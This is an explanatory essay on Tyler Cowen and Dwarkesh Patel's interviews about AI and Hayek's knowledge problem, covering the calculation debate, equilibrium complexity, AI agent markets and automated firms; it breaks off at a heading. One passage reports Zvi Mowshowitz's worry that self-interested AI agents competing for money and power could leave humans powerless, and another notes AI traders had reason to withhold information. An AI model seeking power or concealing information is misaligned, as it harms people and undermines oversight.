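# Tyler Cowen and Dwarkesh Patel on AI, Hayek's knowledge problem and economic growth

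## The two interviews and Hayek's argument

The knowledge problem is Friedrich Hayek's claim that the knowledge an economy needs to allocate its resources well is dispersed among many people, and that no single planner can ever have all of it. Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-British economist, used the claim to argue against central planning, in which one authority, rather than prices set by buyers and sellers, determines what an economy produces and who gets it. The planners he had in mind worked with paper forms and statistical tables. AI reopens the question because a planner today could use software that takes in far more information than any ministry of the 1940s could read. The economist Tyler Cowen and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued over parts of this question in two recorded conversations.

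Cowen teaches at George Mason University, writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme. He admires Hayek but ranks John Stuart Mill as the greater thinker. He also thinks Hayek undervalued "scientism", Hayek's dismissive word for applying the methods of natural science to the study of society.

Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them about AI. His computer science background shows in his questions about what happens to an economic argument when the number of minds increases a thousandfold. He makes many of his points as questions, so they are better read as challenges to Cowen than as a worked-out position.

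Patel released the earlier conversation, "Hayek, Keynes, and Smith on AI, animal spirits, anarchy, and growth", on 31 January 2024. It was his third interview with Cowen, recorded at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The occasion was Cowen's book *GOAT: Who is the Greatest Economist of all Time and Why Does it Matter?*, which he had put online for free inside GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They discuss Hayek for about 22 minutes of the 101-minute conversation. Cowen announced the episode in a blog post, *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, where he picked out a joke about Keynes's love life and the exchange on AI copies and tacit knowledge.

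The follow-up, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans*, is a 59-minute episode released on 9 January 2025. Patel recorded it in front of an audience in Berkeley at the Progress Conference 2024, a meeting of people who study what makes economies and science advance. The "bottleneck" in the title is an input or institution whose scarcity limits what more of another input can achieve. The discussion of AI is mostly about growth, and planning does not come up. Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth.

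Neither man explicitly asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could run a planned economy, so the reader has to piece the dispute together from four points Patel raised in the first interview. He asked whether Amazon and Uber, with their many drivers and deliveries, are evidence that central planning can work. He asked how markets work when computer scientists have found it intractable to compute a general equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. He asked what Hayek would make of a market among AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, including dealing with other agents and people. And he suggested that billions of AI copies talking to each other might add up to something much more powerful than people expect. The questions about firms and computation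 bear directly on planning. The points about agents and copies, if anything, favor markets over planning, because a market of AI agents is Hayek's kind of order with new participants.

### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek's argument grew out of a debate that began in Vienna just after the First World War. As the economist Lynne Kiesling recounts in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Otto Neurath argued that the war economy had shown central planning to be feasible, and that society might even do without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a planner without markets could not tell a good use of resources from a wasteful one.

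Mises granted that people under socialism could still swap consumer goods, and that money could still exist for that purpose. But the state would own every mine, machine and factory, so nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices. His example was a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. To decide whether the saving is worth the outlay, a planner has to express all of these in one unit. Money prices allow the planner to do this by arithmetic, but without them the planner would have to rely on a vague estimate when deciding whether to build.

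Many socialists already proposed to solve this by counting everything in hours of labour. Mises tested the idea on two products that each take ten hours of labour. One needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce; the other needs nine hours and one unit. The two are equal in labour, but the first uses twice as much of a material that nature may supply only in limited amounts, and counting labour leaves out that scarcity. Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could do without calculation by repeating itself.

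The most influential reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*. He accepted that planners need prices but denied that the prices have to come from private owners. In his scheme, a central planning board announces prices for machines and materials, and state managers treat those prices as fixed and produce as cheaply as they can. The board raises the price of a good when it runs short and lowers the price when stocks pile up, so trial and error replaces the market. Lange thanked Mises for forcing socialists to face the problem and proposed a statue of him in the hall of the planning board.

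In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Abba Lerner (1936) shared Lange's goal but corrected his rules. Lange had wanted each industry to produce the amount at which price equals average cost. Lerner replaced average cost with marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Suppose a railway has too many carriages, so the average seat costs £10 to provide but one more passenger adds only £1 in costs. A traveller who would pay £4 ought to be on the train, but Lange's rule keeps him off. Lerner therefore told managers to produce at the least total cost and to expand output as long as the price covers the marginal cost, even if the enterprise then runs at a loss. He also complained that Lange had copied the end state of perfect competition without asking whether his rules would work in a world that keeps changing before it reaches that state. Hayek, from the opposite political camp, made a fairly similar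 objection.

### What a price carries

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, starts by supposing that a single planner knows all the available resources, all the techniques and everybody's preferences. Finding the best plan would then be a matter of pure logic. In that plan, the rate at which one input can replace another must be the same in all their uses.

An example with two factories shows why. Suppose factory A can replace a tonne of tin with one tonne of aluminium and lose no output, while factory B would need three tonnes. If a tonne of tin moves from A to B, B can release three tonnes of aluminium and A needs only one of them, which leaves two tonnes for other uses. Swaps like this free up metal until the two rates are equal. A planner who knew both rates could order the swap. But if both factories buy at the same market prices and try to keep their costs down, each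 will adjust until its own rate matches the ratio of the two prices. The two rates will then be equal without anyone having compared them.

Hayek argues that no one knows the rates. Some of the relevant knowledge is scientific, and he was willing to suppose that a panel of experts could hold the best of it. The rest he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine stands idle half the day or which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly. For Hayek, economic problems arise only because things change, so the person on the spot has to decide. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy,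 which Hayek illustrates with the example of tin.

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises either way, and Hayek thought it significant that it does not matter which happened. A few people who know about the new demand redirect tin towards it, others fill the resulting gap, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes, the substitutes of those substitutes, and everything made with any of them. Nearly all the people who end up using less tin do so without knowing what caused the change.

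As a hypothetical example, suppose the price of tin rises by £3,000 a tonne. A canning firm that can switch to a lacquer coating for an extra £1,000 per tonne of tin saved will do so, while an electronics firm whose solder would cost £20,000 a tonne to replace will keep buying. Tin is therefore saved where saving it costs least. To get the same result by command, a planning board would need both firms' figures, and the canning firm may not have worked out its own until the price rose.

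Users learn from the price how scarce tin has become relative to other things, but not why. Hayek thought this saved them effort, but it doesn't always. A firm deciding whether to rebuild a plant around aluminium would want to know whether a tin mine has closed for a month or for good. Mises had already admitted that economic accounts also leave out things without a price, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks may spoil.

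Cowen added a more damaging case in the 2024 interview. A price reflects what one more unit is worth to buyers, but not the inframarginal value, which is how much they would lose if the supply stopped altogether. During the Covid pandemic, countries at the back of the queue for Indian vaccines found out how large that loss could be, and Cowen called this a market failure. He also disputed Patel's picture of the price as a single dial. Besides prices, people in markets watch quantities, the speed of other people's reactions and the terms of a deal, and Cowen thought that Hayek only sometimes remembered this. Hayek does make the point in a parenthesis in the 1945 essay, where he says that when quoted prices are rigid, much of the adjustment happens through other terms of the contract.

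The tin story does not prove that coordination without prices is impossible. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind holding all the information to reach the same solution. But he claimed that no such mind exists, and that nobody had yet designed a system that did the job without prices while leaving people free to choose their work and use their own knowledge. He was comparing known systems, so a new kind of system could in principle overturn his conclusion. Cockshott and Cottrell (1996) maintain that modern information technology already has.

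### Competition as a discovery procedure

The tin example concerns facts that somebody already knows. In his 1968 Kiel lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (English translation 2002), Hayek argued that competition also finds facts that would otherwise remain unknown or at least unused. He compared it to a race, which nobody would hold if everyone knew beforehand who was going to win. Competition even has to establish which goods are scarce. A textbook model that takes the goods, costs and wants as given therefore leaves out the process of discovering them.

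The same lecture has Hayek's clearest remarks on what economists now call tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words or data. He said that each person has a particular mix of skills, most of which the person could not list for a government agency. Much of this knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities, which people can use only when prices show what others want and how badly. A shopkeeper who tried to write down everything she knows would leave out most of this knowledge, some of which would not exist yet.

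In 1968, Hayek conceded that markets produce less than an economy could if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available at one point and fed into a computer. He thought it unfair to hold markets to that standard because no known method could reach it, which was a safe claim at the time.

Hayek acknowledged a weakness in his argument. If competition is useful only where nobody knows the facts in advance, nobody can check how many of them it uncovered or missed. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought history settled that comparison in favour of competition. The comparison can show that markets beat the planning people have tried, but it is much weaker evidence about planning with tools that no society has yet had. Cowen called an essay on this theme one of the greatest in all of economics.

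### Four obstacles to planning

These writers raised several different objections, and a new technology might remove one but not the others. The objections are easier to tell apart if we imagine a planning board handling the tin shortage in Hayek's example.

The board has to gather knowledge before the facts change. It needs to know that the mine has flooded, and that the canner could use lacquer but the electronics firm could not. Better reporting and more sensors would help with whatever people can write down or a machine can record, but tacit knowledge is harder to gather.

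Even with every figure in hand, the board still has to work out who should get how much tin, along with everything else whose best use depends on the answer. In 1935 Hayek estimated that this would involve hundreds of thousands of equations. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko later joked that a fully balanced plan for the coming year would take 30,000 years to prepare with the help of computers. But Lange's board does not solve the equations. It adjusts prices in response to shortages and surpluses, and he later welcomed the computer as a faster way of doing the same job. By 1945 Hayek's case no longer rested on the difficulty of computation, so faster machines alone do not answer it.

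Discovering knowledge differs from gathering it, because the knowledge may not exist yet. The best response to the shortage may be a coating that no one has invented. A board can pay for laboratories and trials, but it must then decide which hunches to fund and when to stop a trial that is going badly. Under competition, many people make those decisions separately, with their own money or their backers'.

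Finally, people need a reason to act on the plan. The canner who saves tin at market prices keeps the difference, while a state manager with a full warehouse may prefer to report an empty one. Mises thought socialist enterprises would have no internal pressure to improve because their managers had no stake of their own. Hayek argued in 1945 that providing such incentives was part of the problem that prices solve. He had already asked in 1940, in response to Lange, what would motivate the managers and who would check their calculations. Lerner's rule makes that checking harder because it requires some well-run enterprises to operate at a loss. The board can no longer take a loss as a sign of bad management, so it has to send inspectors to work out what each plant could have done instead.

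## Whether firms and computers show that planning can work

Patel asked whether companies like Amazon and Uber are evidence that central planning can work. Amazon decides centrally which warehouse holds which goods and which van carries them, and Uber's software matches drivers with passengers.

Economists have argued about this since Ronald Coase's article *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase, a British economist, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. He answered that using the market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employer avoids many of these costs by hiring people who agree to follow instructions within certain limits. Workers usually change departments because a manager tells them to, not because a price has changed. Coase therefore saw firms as areas of planning inside a market. They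 grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

Cowen said Patel's question is embarrassing for followers of Coase, but that he isn't one. In his view "the firm is the market", because it is always making contracts with outsiders and has to pass market tests. On this view, Amazon's success is a success of the market.

The dispute is partly about what counts as planning. Nobody in an Amazon warehouse bids for the next parcel, so Coase's description fits there. But his followers can also answer Patel by pointing out that Amazon's managers can look up what a van or an hour of labour costs, and that their accounts show whether customers will cover those costs. Mises's planner had no such prices for machines and materials. Uber looks even less like planning by command. Its software raises fares when passengers outnumber drivers, and each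 driver decides whether the trip is worth taking. This is fairly close to Lange's planning board, though Uber prices only one service, and drivers and passengers can switch to rival apps.

Patel then asked why state production couldn't face market tests too, such as through imports and exports. Cowen agreed that it sometimes does. Singapore's government hospitals compete with private ones and, despite some state support, "seem to be fine". The American government also plans and pays for weapons that Boeing and Lockheed build, and Cowen thought it had at times done this well. He said that people, especially libertarians, overrate the distinction between government and market, but that a lot of government bureaucracy is terrible and faces no serious market check.

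Singapore's public hospitals are some evidence for state ownership but not much for central planning. A public hospital there can compare its costs with those of a private hospital, and it can lose patients to one. If the state took over every hospital and all their suppliers, both checks would disappear. Amazon and the hospitals are good evidence that planning can work inside a larger market. They don't show how much of an economy one authority could plan before too few outside prices were left to guide it, and neither Cowen nor Patel suggested a limit.

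### The Soviet economy

Cowen said that even the Soviet Union was not centrally planned for most of its history. He said the early attempts at true central planning after the revolution failed totally, and Lenin soon abandoned them. The state later set targets for things like steel and weapons, but managers largely ran their enterprises for their own benefit. Cowen credited the economist Paul Craig Roberts with the idea that managers kept prices too low so that they could take bribes. Suppose a machine officially sells for 1,000 roubles but buyers would pay 1,600. There aren't enough machines for everyone who wants one at the official price, so the manager can choose the buyer and take a bribe of up to 600 roubles.

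When Patel asked why the Soviet economy had nevertheless grown quickly, Cowen pointed to post-war rebuilding, which he thinks central planning can do relatively well, and above all to urbanisation. A farm worker who produces almost nothing will produce much more in a city, even under a bad system, but this source of growth eventually runs out.

If Cowen is right, the later Soviet record supports Hayek's case against central planning less than people usually assume. But the same record suggests that central plans are hard to keep in place, because managers distort them to serve their own interests, and a better computer would not have changed those interests.

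The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate in June 2023 that it would not have prevented the Soviet famine of the early 1930s either. Five million Ukrainians died, he wrote, although Stalin had enough information to prevent those deaths and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Acemoglu thought it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do. Even if it could, he would worry about the power of whoever controlled it. Cowen similarly told Patel that if one mind understood or controlled everything, its corruptibility would be a great concern.

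Acemoglu's second worry bears on Cowen's defence of large firms. In 2023 he saw Google and Microsoft leading AI development, and he feared that much of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. Control over data also makes it hard for new firms to enter the market. Amazon faces a market test only as long as its customers, workers and suppliers can go elsewhere. Acemoglu concluded that regulation may be necessary to keep information decentralised, which is awkward for those who cite Hayek against regulation.

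### What is hard about finding an equilibrium

Patel's other challenge came from computer science. Researchers have found that computing a general equilibrium is intractable even for a planner who has all the information, so Patel asked how markets manage it.

Much of this research uses a simple model called a Fisher market, in which each buyer has a fixed budget and the quantity of each good is fixed. In equilibrium, every buyer has the best bundle their budget allows, and supply equals demand for every good. A computer can find the equilibrium of some Fisher markets in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) lists several such cases, including markets where a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another.

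Real buyers often violate that condition. A household that needs a fixed amount of heating, for example, spends more on it and less on other things when its price rises. Deligkas and colleagues study a class of buyers that includes this household. Each buyer's benefit from a good rises in straight segments that get flatter as the quantity increases, and the buyer's total benefit is the sum across goods.

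For these buyers, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class, according to *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009). "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone.

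Deligkas and colleagues prove that the problem is still PPAD-complete for a planner who would accept nearly right prices, if the gap between supply and demand must stay within about 9% of supply for every good. To prove this, they construct a market that works like an electronic circuit. Each good represents one variable, with a low price for 0 and a high price for 1. They choose the buyers' budgets and tastes so that a high price for one good leads to a low price for another, just as a NOT gate turns 1 into 0. Anyone who could quickly find approximate equilibrium prices for this market could also quickly solve the circuit problem, which is itself PPAD-complete.

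The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some markets are hard, but an actual economy need not be one of them. It also depends on the unproved assumption that PPAD problems have no fast solution. That assumption would be false if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

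The theorem's most important assumption for the planning debate is that the computer starts with a complete list of every buyer's budget and preferences. Hayek denied that a planner could ever have such a list. A planner therefore faces the computational difficulty in addition to Hayek's, and could overcome either one without overcoming the other.

### Getting into the next day

Cowen told Patel that markets only find something that "gets us into the next day", not a general equilibrium. He said this is enough as long as wealth doesn't fall and people don't all quit, because things can then improve. Many foolish new businesses fail along the way, but they disappear fairly quickly.

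This resolves Patel's puzzle. If trading always brought an economy to equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, a computer could imitate the traders and get there too. The hardness results make that unlikely, so markets probably often fail to reach equilibrium.

But a planning board can also work with an imperfect allocation, as long as it keeps the shops stocked while the board corrects its mistakes. Cowen accepted this. He said the computational limit didn't worry him "for either the market or planning", because planning, where it works, doesn't work by computing an equilibrium. He attributed the success of Singapore's hospitals to managers who want to do their work well and enough staff who cooperate.

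The answer also makes markets harder to defend. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, no one in a competitive equilibrium can gain without someone else losing. If markets don't reach equilibrium, that proof doesn't apply to them directly, and their defenders have to show that markets correct mistakes better than planners do. Getting into the next day is too low a standard for that, since the Soviet Union did it for nearly seventy years. Patel suggested a better standard when he recalled Hayek's view that the most interesting part of competition is the movement from one equilibrium to another, while firms work out what to produce and how. Cowen agreed.

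### Linear programming and Lange's computer

Linear programming, a classic planning tool, finds the plan that maximises some total, such as the value of output, within limits on resources. The relationships have to be linear, so that making twice as many ploughs takes twice as much steel. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered the method for production planning. George Dantzig invented the simplex method, the best-known way of solving such problems, after the US Air Force asked him for help allocating resources, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

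Suppose a workshop has 100 tonnes of steel and 160 days of labour. A plough takes one tonne and two days, and the planner values it at £3,000. A cart takes one tonne and one day, and the planner values it at £2,000. The best plan is 60 ploughs and 40 carts, worth £260,000. With one more tonne of steel, the workshop could make 59 ploughs and 42 carts, worth £261,000. The extra tonne is therefore worth £1,000 to the plan, even though nobody has bought or sold any steel.

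This is a serious reply to Mises, because it produces a price for steel without a steel market. But the planner first had to know what each product requires and how much a plough is worth compared with a cart. The problem is also much simpler than finding a general equilibrium, because the workshop has a single objective. In an economy, every buyer has a separate objective, and what each can afford depends on the prices the computer has to calculate.

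Computers have been able to solve linear programs in polynomial time for decades. However, Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older guarantee let the number of arithmetic steps grow with the length of the numbers in the data. Recording the steel stock to the nearest gram instead of the nearest tonne could mean more steps. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Finding one was the ninth problem on a famous list by the mathematician Stephen Smale, and it was still unsolved when Natura (2026) discussed it in February in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November.

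This is a major result in mathematics, but it changes little for a planner. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that nobody has seen the simplex method run slowly in practice, and companies already use it for supply chains. The new algorithm needs the same data about steel, labour and the value of a plough, and it doesn't help planners gather that data faster.

Lange expected computers to settle the debate. In 1967 he wrote that a computer would solve the equations "in less than a second", and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes him alongside Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who predicted that big data and AI would give planning a growing role over the next three decades. Lange's confidence was reasonable for linear plans of moderate size, but no known method always computes a general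 equilibrium quickly, even on today's machines.

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, object that Lange and Ma misunderstand the problem. They argue that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and an unchanging economy has assumed the calculation problem away. Those assumptions also rule out innovation and the discovery of new opportunities, which are the reasons for having competition.

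A recent simulation illustrates how much a comparison of planning with markets can depend on who gets the data. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with a market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner estimates final demand, *d*, with some error, then calculates each sector's total output, *x*, from the equation *x = Ax + d*. The table *A* records how much of each product goes into making the others. The program gives this table to the planner, but the market's firms don't use it. They adjust their output and prices over ten periods. The planner averaged 0.10 on a measure of welfare loss, compared with 0.31 for the market. In one representative economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm. Fernández Salguero accepts that the result doesn't establish that planning is better.

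Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* rejects the claim that advances in computing make no difference to socialist planning. It is right at least about speed, because a planner who can recalculate every night can respond to what people reported that day, while a plan that takes a year to prepare is out of date by the time it is ready. Boettke and Candela's objection still holds for knowledge that nobody has reported or discovered yet.

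### What a price leaves out

Patel also asked whether an economy becomes fragile when no single mind understands how its parts fit together. Cowen replied that no system can avoid this, but he conceded that prices had been a poor warning of what countries would lose if cut off from Indian vaccines.

Suppose a country buys 100 doses at $20 each. The keenest buyer values a dose at $200, and the values fall in a straight line to $20 for the last dose. If the last dose doesn't arrive, the buyers lose something worth $20 and keep the $20, so they are hardly worse off. If none arrive, they lose vaccine worth $11,000 and keep $2,000, so they are $9,000 worse off.

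A second country might also buy 100 doses at $20, but with values that run only from $25 down to $20. If it lost every dose, its buyers would be worse off by just $250, after counting the money they saved. Both countries pay the same price for the same quantity, so an observer who saw only those figures could not tell which one badly needed a second supplier.

Governments share the blame for what Cowen called a market failure, because India restricted vaccine exports in 2021 and countries without doses could not simply outbid others for them. A planner would not automatically do better, because it can't tell from sales how much people value all the doses together, and people would have reason to exaggerate if a health ministry asked them. Still, a government doesn't need exact figures to see that running out of vaccine in a pandemic would be a disaster, and it can pay for a stockpile in advance.

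Lange's board would have the same difficulty, since it relies on prices and stocks of goods. Cowen told Patel that, outside the idealised markets of economic theory, a price is not a "sufficient statistic", meaning a single number that contains everything relevant to a decision. A board that copied only the market's prices would therefore miss the other signals that traders watch.

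## Whether AI can gather or replace dispersed knowledge

Faster computers do not give a planner other people's knowledge. AI might, because it can read what people write, record what they do and act on their behalf. But in the 2024 interview, Patel asked about a market among AI agents, not about a planner.

Cowen said economists at George Mason had written about this in the 1980s, in a research programme led by Don Lavoie. As far as he could remember, some of them had talked to Hayek, who found it interesting and in the spirit of his own work. Cowen predicted that AI agents will create their own markets. They may pay in Bitcoin at first and later develop their own currencies. Their property rights would start from something like NFTs (digital records of who owns a particular item). He expected this economy to start as a small part of GDP and grow, and thought it would "show Hayek to have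 been right" about how decentralised systems evolve.

Patel wondered whether AI agents would trade separately from humans, since they can communicate with each other much faster. Cowen saw no reason for that. He said that if he needed a proofreader, he would tell his AI assistant to hire another AI, and then stop thinking about it. People would deal with each other through assistants too, and those who delegate well would become much more productive than those who don't.

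Even if all of this happens, it will be weak evidence against planning, because a defender of planning could accept that markets can form among software agents. A real test would compare the agents' market with a planner who has equally good AI.

### Billions of copies

Cowen also used Hayek to argue for modest expectations. He doubted that ever-smarter models would solve every hard problem, because the universe may not be that "legible". Patel thought Hayek could support the opposite view, because billions of AI copies might form a decentralised order with tacit knowledge of its own.

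Cowen agreed that such networks would be very productive, although human behaviour and regulation would hold them back. But he thought nobody yet understands what tacit knowledge means for an AI. Perhaps none of an AI's knowledge is tacit, or perhaps much of it is, since even GPT-4's creators could not fully understand how it works. In a lecture, *Economics, Hayek, and Large Language Models*, he also asked whether knowledge that people can't articulate has become more or less important.

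For the planning debate, whether an AI's knowledge can be transferred may matter more than whether it is tacit. A skilled worker can't pass on her skill by describing it, but a company can copy an AI's skill by copying a file, even if nobody can put the skill into words. But copies of the same file start with the same knowledge, and they only have dispersed knowledge once they have worked in different places and for different people.

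Both men were picturing many AI agents, not one planner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in February 2024 that Cowen never asks where competition among such agents leads. He argued that if people hand more and more of the economy to self-interested agents, competition will favour those best at acquiring money and power, and he asked how humans would survive that. Hayek explained how a market uses what its participants know, but his argument does not address whether the outcome would be good for people who had become minor participants.

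Mowshowitz also thought the prediction fitted badly with Cowen's call later in the interview for some set of nations to establish dominance in AI and so buy time. Dominance would require governments or a few companies to control access to the best models. Mowshowitz accepted that agents could still trade under such control, and this seems the most natural way to reconcile Cowen's two positions. But whoever could switch off the agents would have power over the whole market, so it would no longer be very decentralised.

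### Experiments with agent markets

In January 2024 all this was speculation. Researchers have since run small markets of AI agents, and *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested Hayek's idea most directly. Three AI traders each received private information about a yes-or-no question, and their combined information gave the answer. They traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, so its price could be read as the probability of a yes. A trader who thought the price was too high would sell, which lowered the price, and the others could try to infer from the drop what that trader knew.

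Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026. In the two easier set-ups, the median final probability for the right answer was almost 1. It fell to 0.73 in the hard set-up and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. The hardest resembles a puzzle in which people can see whether others have dirty faces, but have to work out from the others' behaviour whether their own is dirty. Three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in April in everything except the hardest set-up. In that set-up, their markets ended with probabilities near 0.5, whereas some earlier markets had ended with a high probability on the wrong answer. Human traders have similar trouble. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

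A central computer with all the private information could have answered every question correctly. So in this experiment, collecting the knowledge would work better than trading on it, provided the agents reported it honestly. They had a reason not to, because they could profit from what the others didn't know. Letting them post public messages did not make the markets more accurate, and the messages were usually shorter than their private notes.

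Prices also help only if buyers compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, all represented by AI agents. Each customer's agent had to find the business that offered the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. When the program gave agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But when agents searched for themselves, they chose worse from longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

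The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. In a market like that, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. These were 2025 models, so later ones may compare offers more carefully.

In *Project Deal* (2026), a market for real goods, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let an agent bargain for each of them without further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some people got a weaker version of Claude. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold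 it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had worked out his taste remarkably well from an interview of less than ten minutes, but it lacked a fact about his circumstances that he could have supplied if the subject had come up.

However, more information doesn't always help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that AI agents miss beneficial trades when they share too little, but that extra detail can make them argue harder over how to divide the gains.

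### One mind for a whole firm

In 2025, a year after the interview, Patel used the idea of copies very differently in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

The firm can copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, with their tacit knowledge intact. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. The copies here report to one mind, whereas those in the interview formed a decentralised order.

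If merging works, it removes much of the difficulty Hayek saw in gathering knowledge, at least inside the firm. The copies don't have to describe what they have learned, and Patel thinks they would have little reason to hide it. In a footnote, however, he suggests that the AIs may be better off communicating in words or similar tokens, because having to compress information helps turn it into insight. In that case the central AI would still work from summaries, although far better ones than a human chief executive gets.

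In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects firms to become much larger as the cost of coordinating inside them falls, but he calls a single giant firm taking over the economy "not inevitable". He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. A firm that grows too large may keep improving its plans by its own standards while moving away from what customers want. This is close to Cowen's point that Amazon has to pass market tests.

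### When should headquarters own everything?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model the case for centralisation mathematically. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Afterwards, everyone divides the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager who owns her shop and ovens could carry on alone if negotiations failed, which she could not do if headquarters owned them. Owning them therefore gets her a larger share and gives her more reason to make the effort.

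The parameter λ measures the gain from coordination. If directing several cafés together makes a manager's extra effort 50% more productive, λ is 1.5. The parameter α is the return on that effort when the manager works alone, divided by the return when she works with headquarters.

With two cafés, central ownership multiplies one part of the manager's reward, which has a weight of 1/6, by λ. Local ownership leaves that part unchanged but adds her fallback, which is worth α and has a weight of 1/2. She therefore has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so central ownership is certain to produce more when this condition holds.

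Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose the ovens are worthless without knowledge of the neighbourhood, and only the manager can have that knowledge. If headquarters owned the ovens, it would gain nothing, because it couldn't use them without her, and she would lose her fallback. Local ownership is therefore better. But if AI can turn what she knows into data, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the earlier condition applies again.

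Headquarters also has limited attention. Suppose there are N similar cafés, each counted as one asset, and headquarters can process K of them. Central ownership is certain to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can only keep track of ten, because the gains from those ten must make up for the lost effort in the other ninety. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2, so a coordination gain of 50% would be more than enough.

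This is a sufficient condition, so central ownership may still be better when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own investments are especially valuable. The result also concerns who should own assets, not how an economy would work without market prices. A real chain would still buy its flour and sell its coffee in markets. The model also rules out deals between two managers that exclude headquarters, although people in Hayek's market coordinate through such deals.

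The model also assumes that AI can extract the manager's knowledge. If she expects to lose her café once headquarters has recorded what she knows, she has good reason to keep some of it to herself. Fernández Salguero included a small test of honesty in the planning simulation, and people who exaggerated to the planner ended up worse off on average. This shows only that the chosen penalties deterred one kind of exaggeration, not that people would be honest if they could lie in other ways or agree on a story beforehand.

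### Cookies, Walmart and the local restaurant

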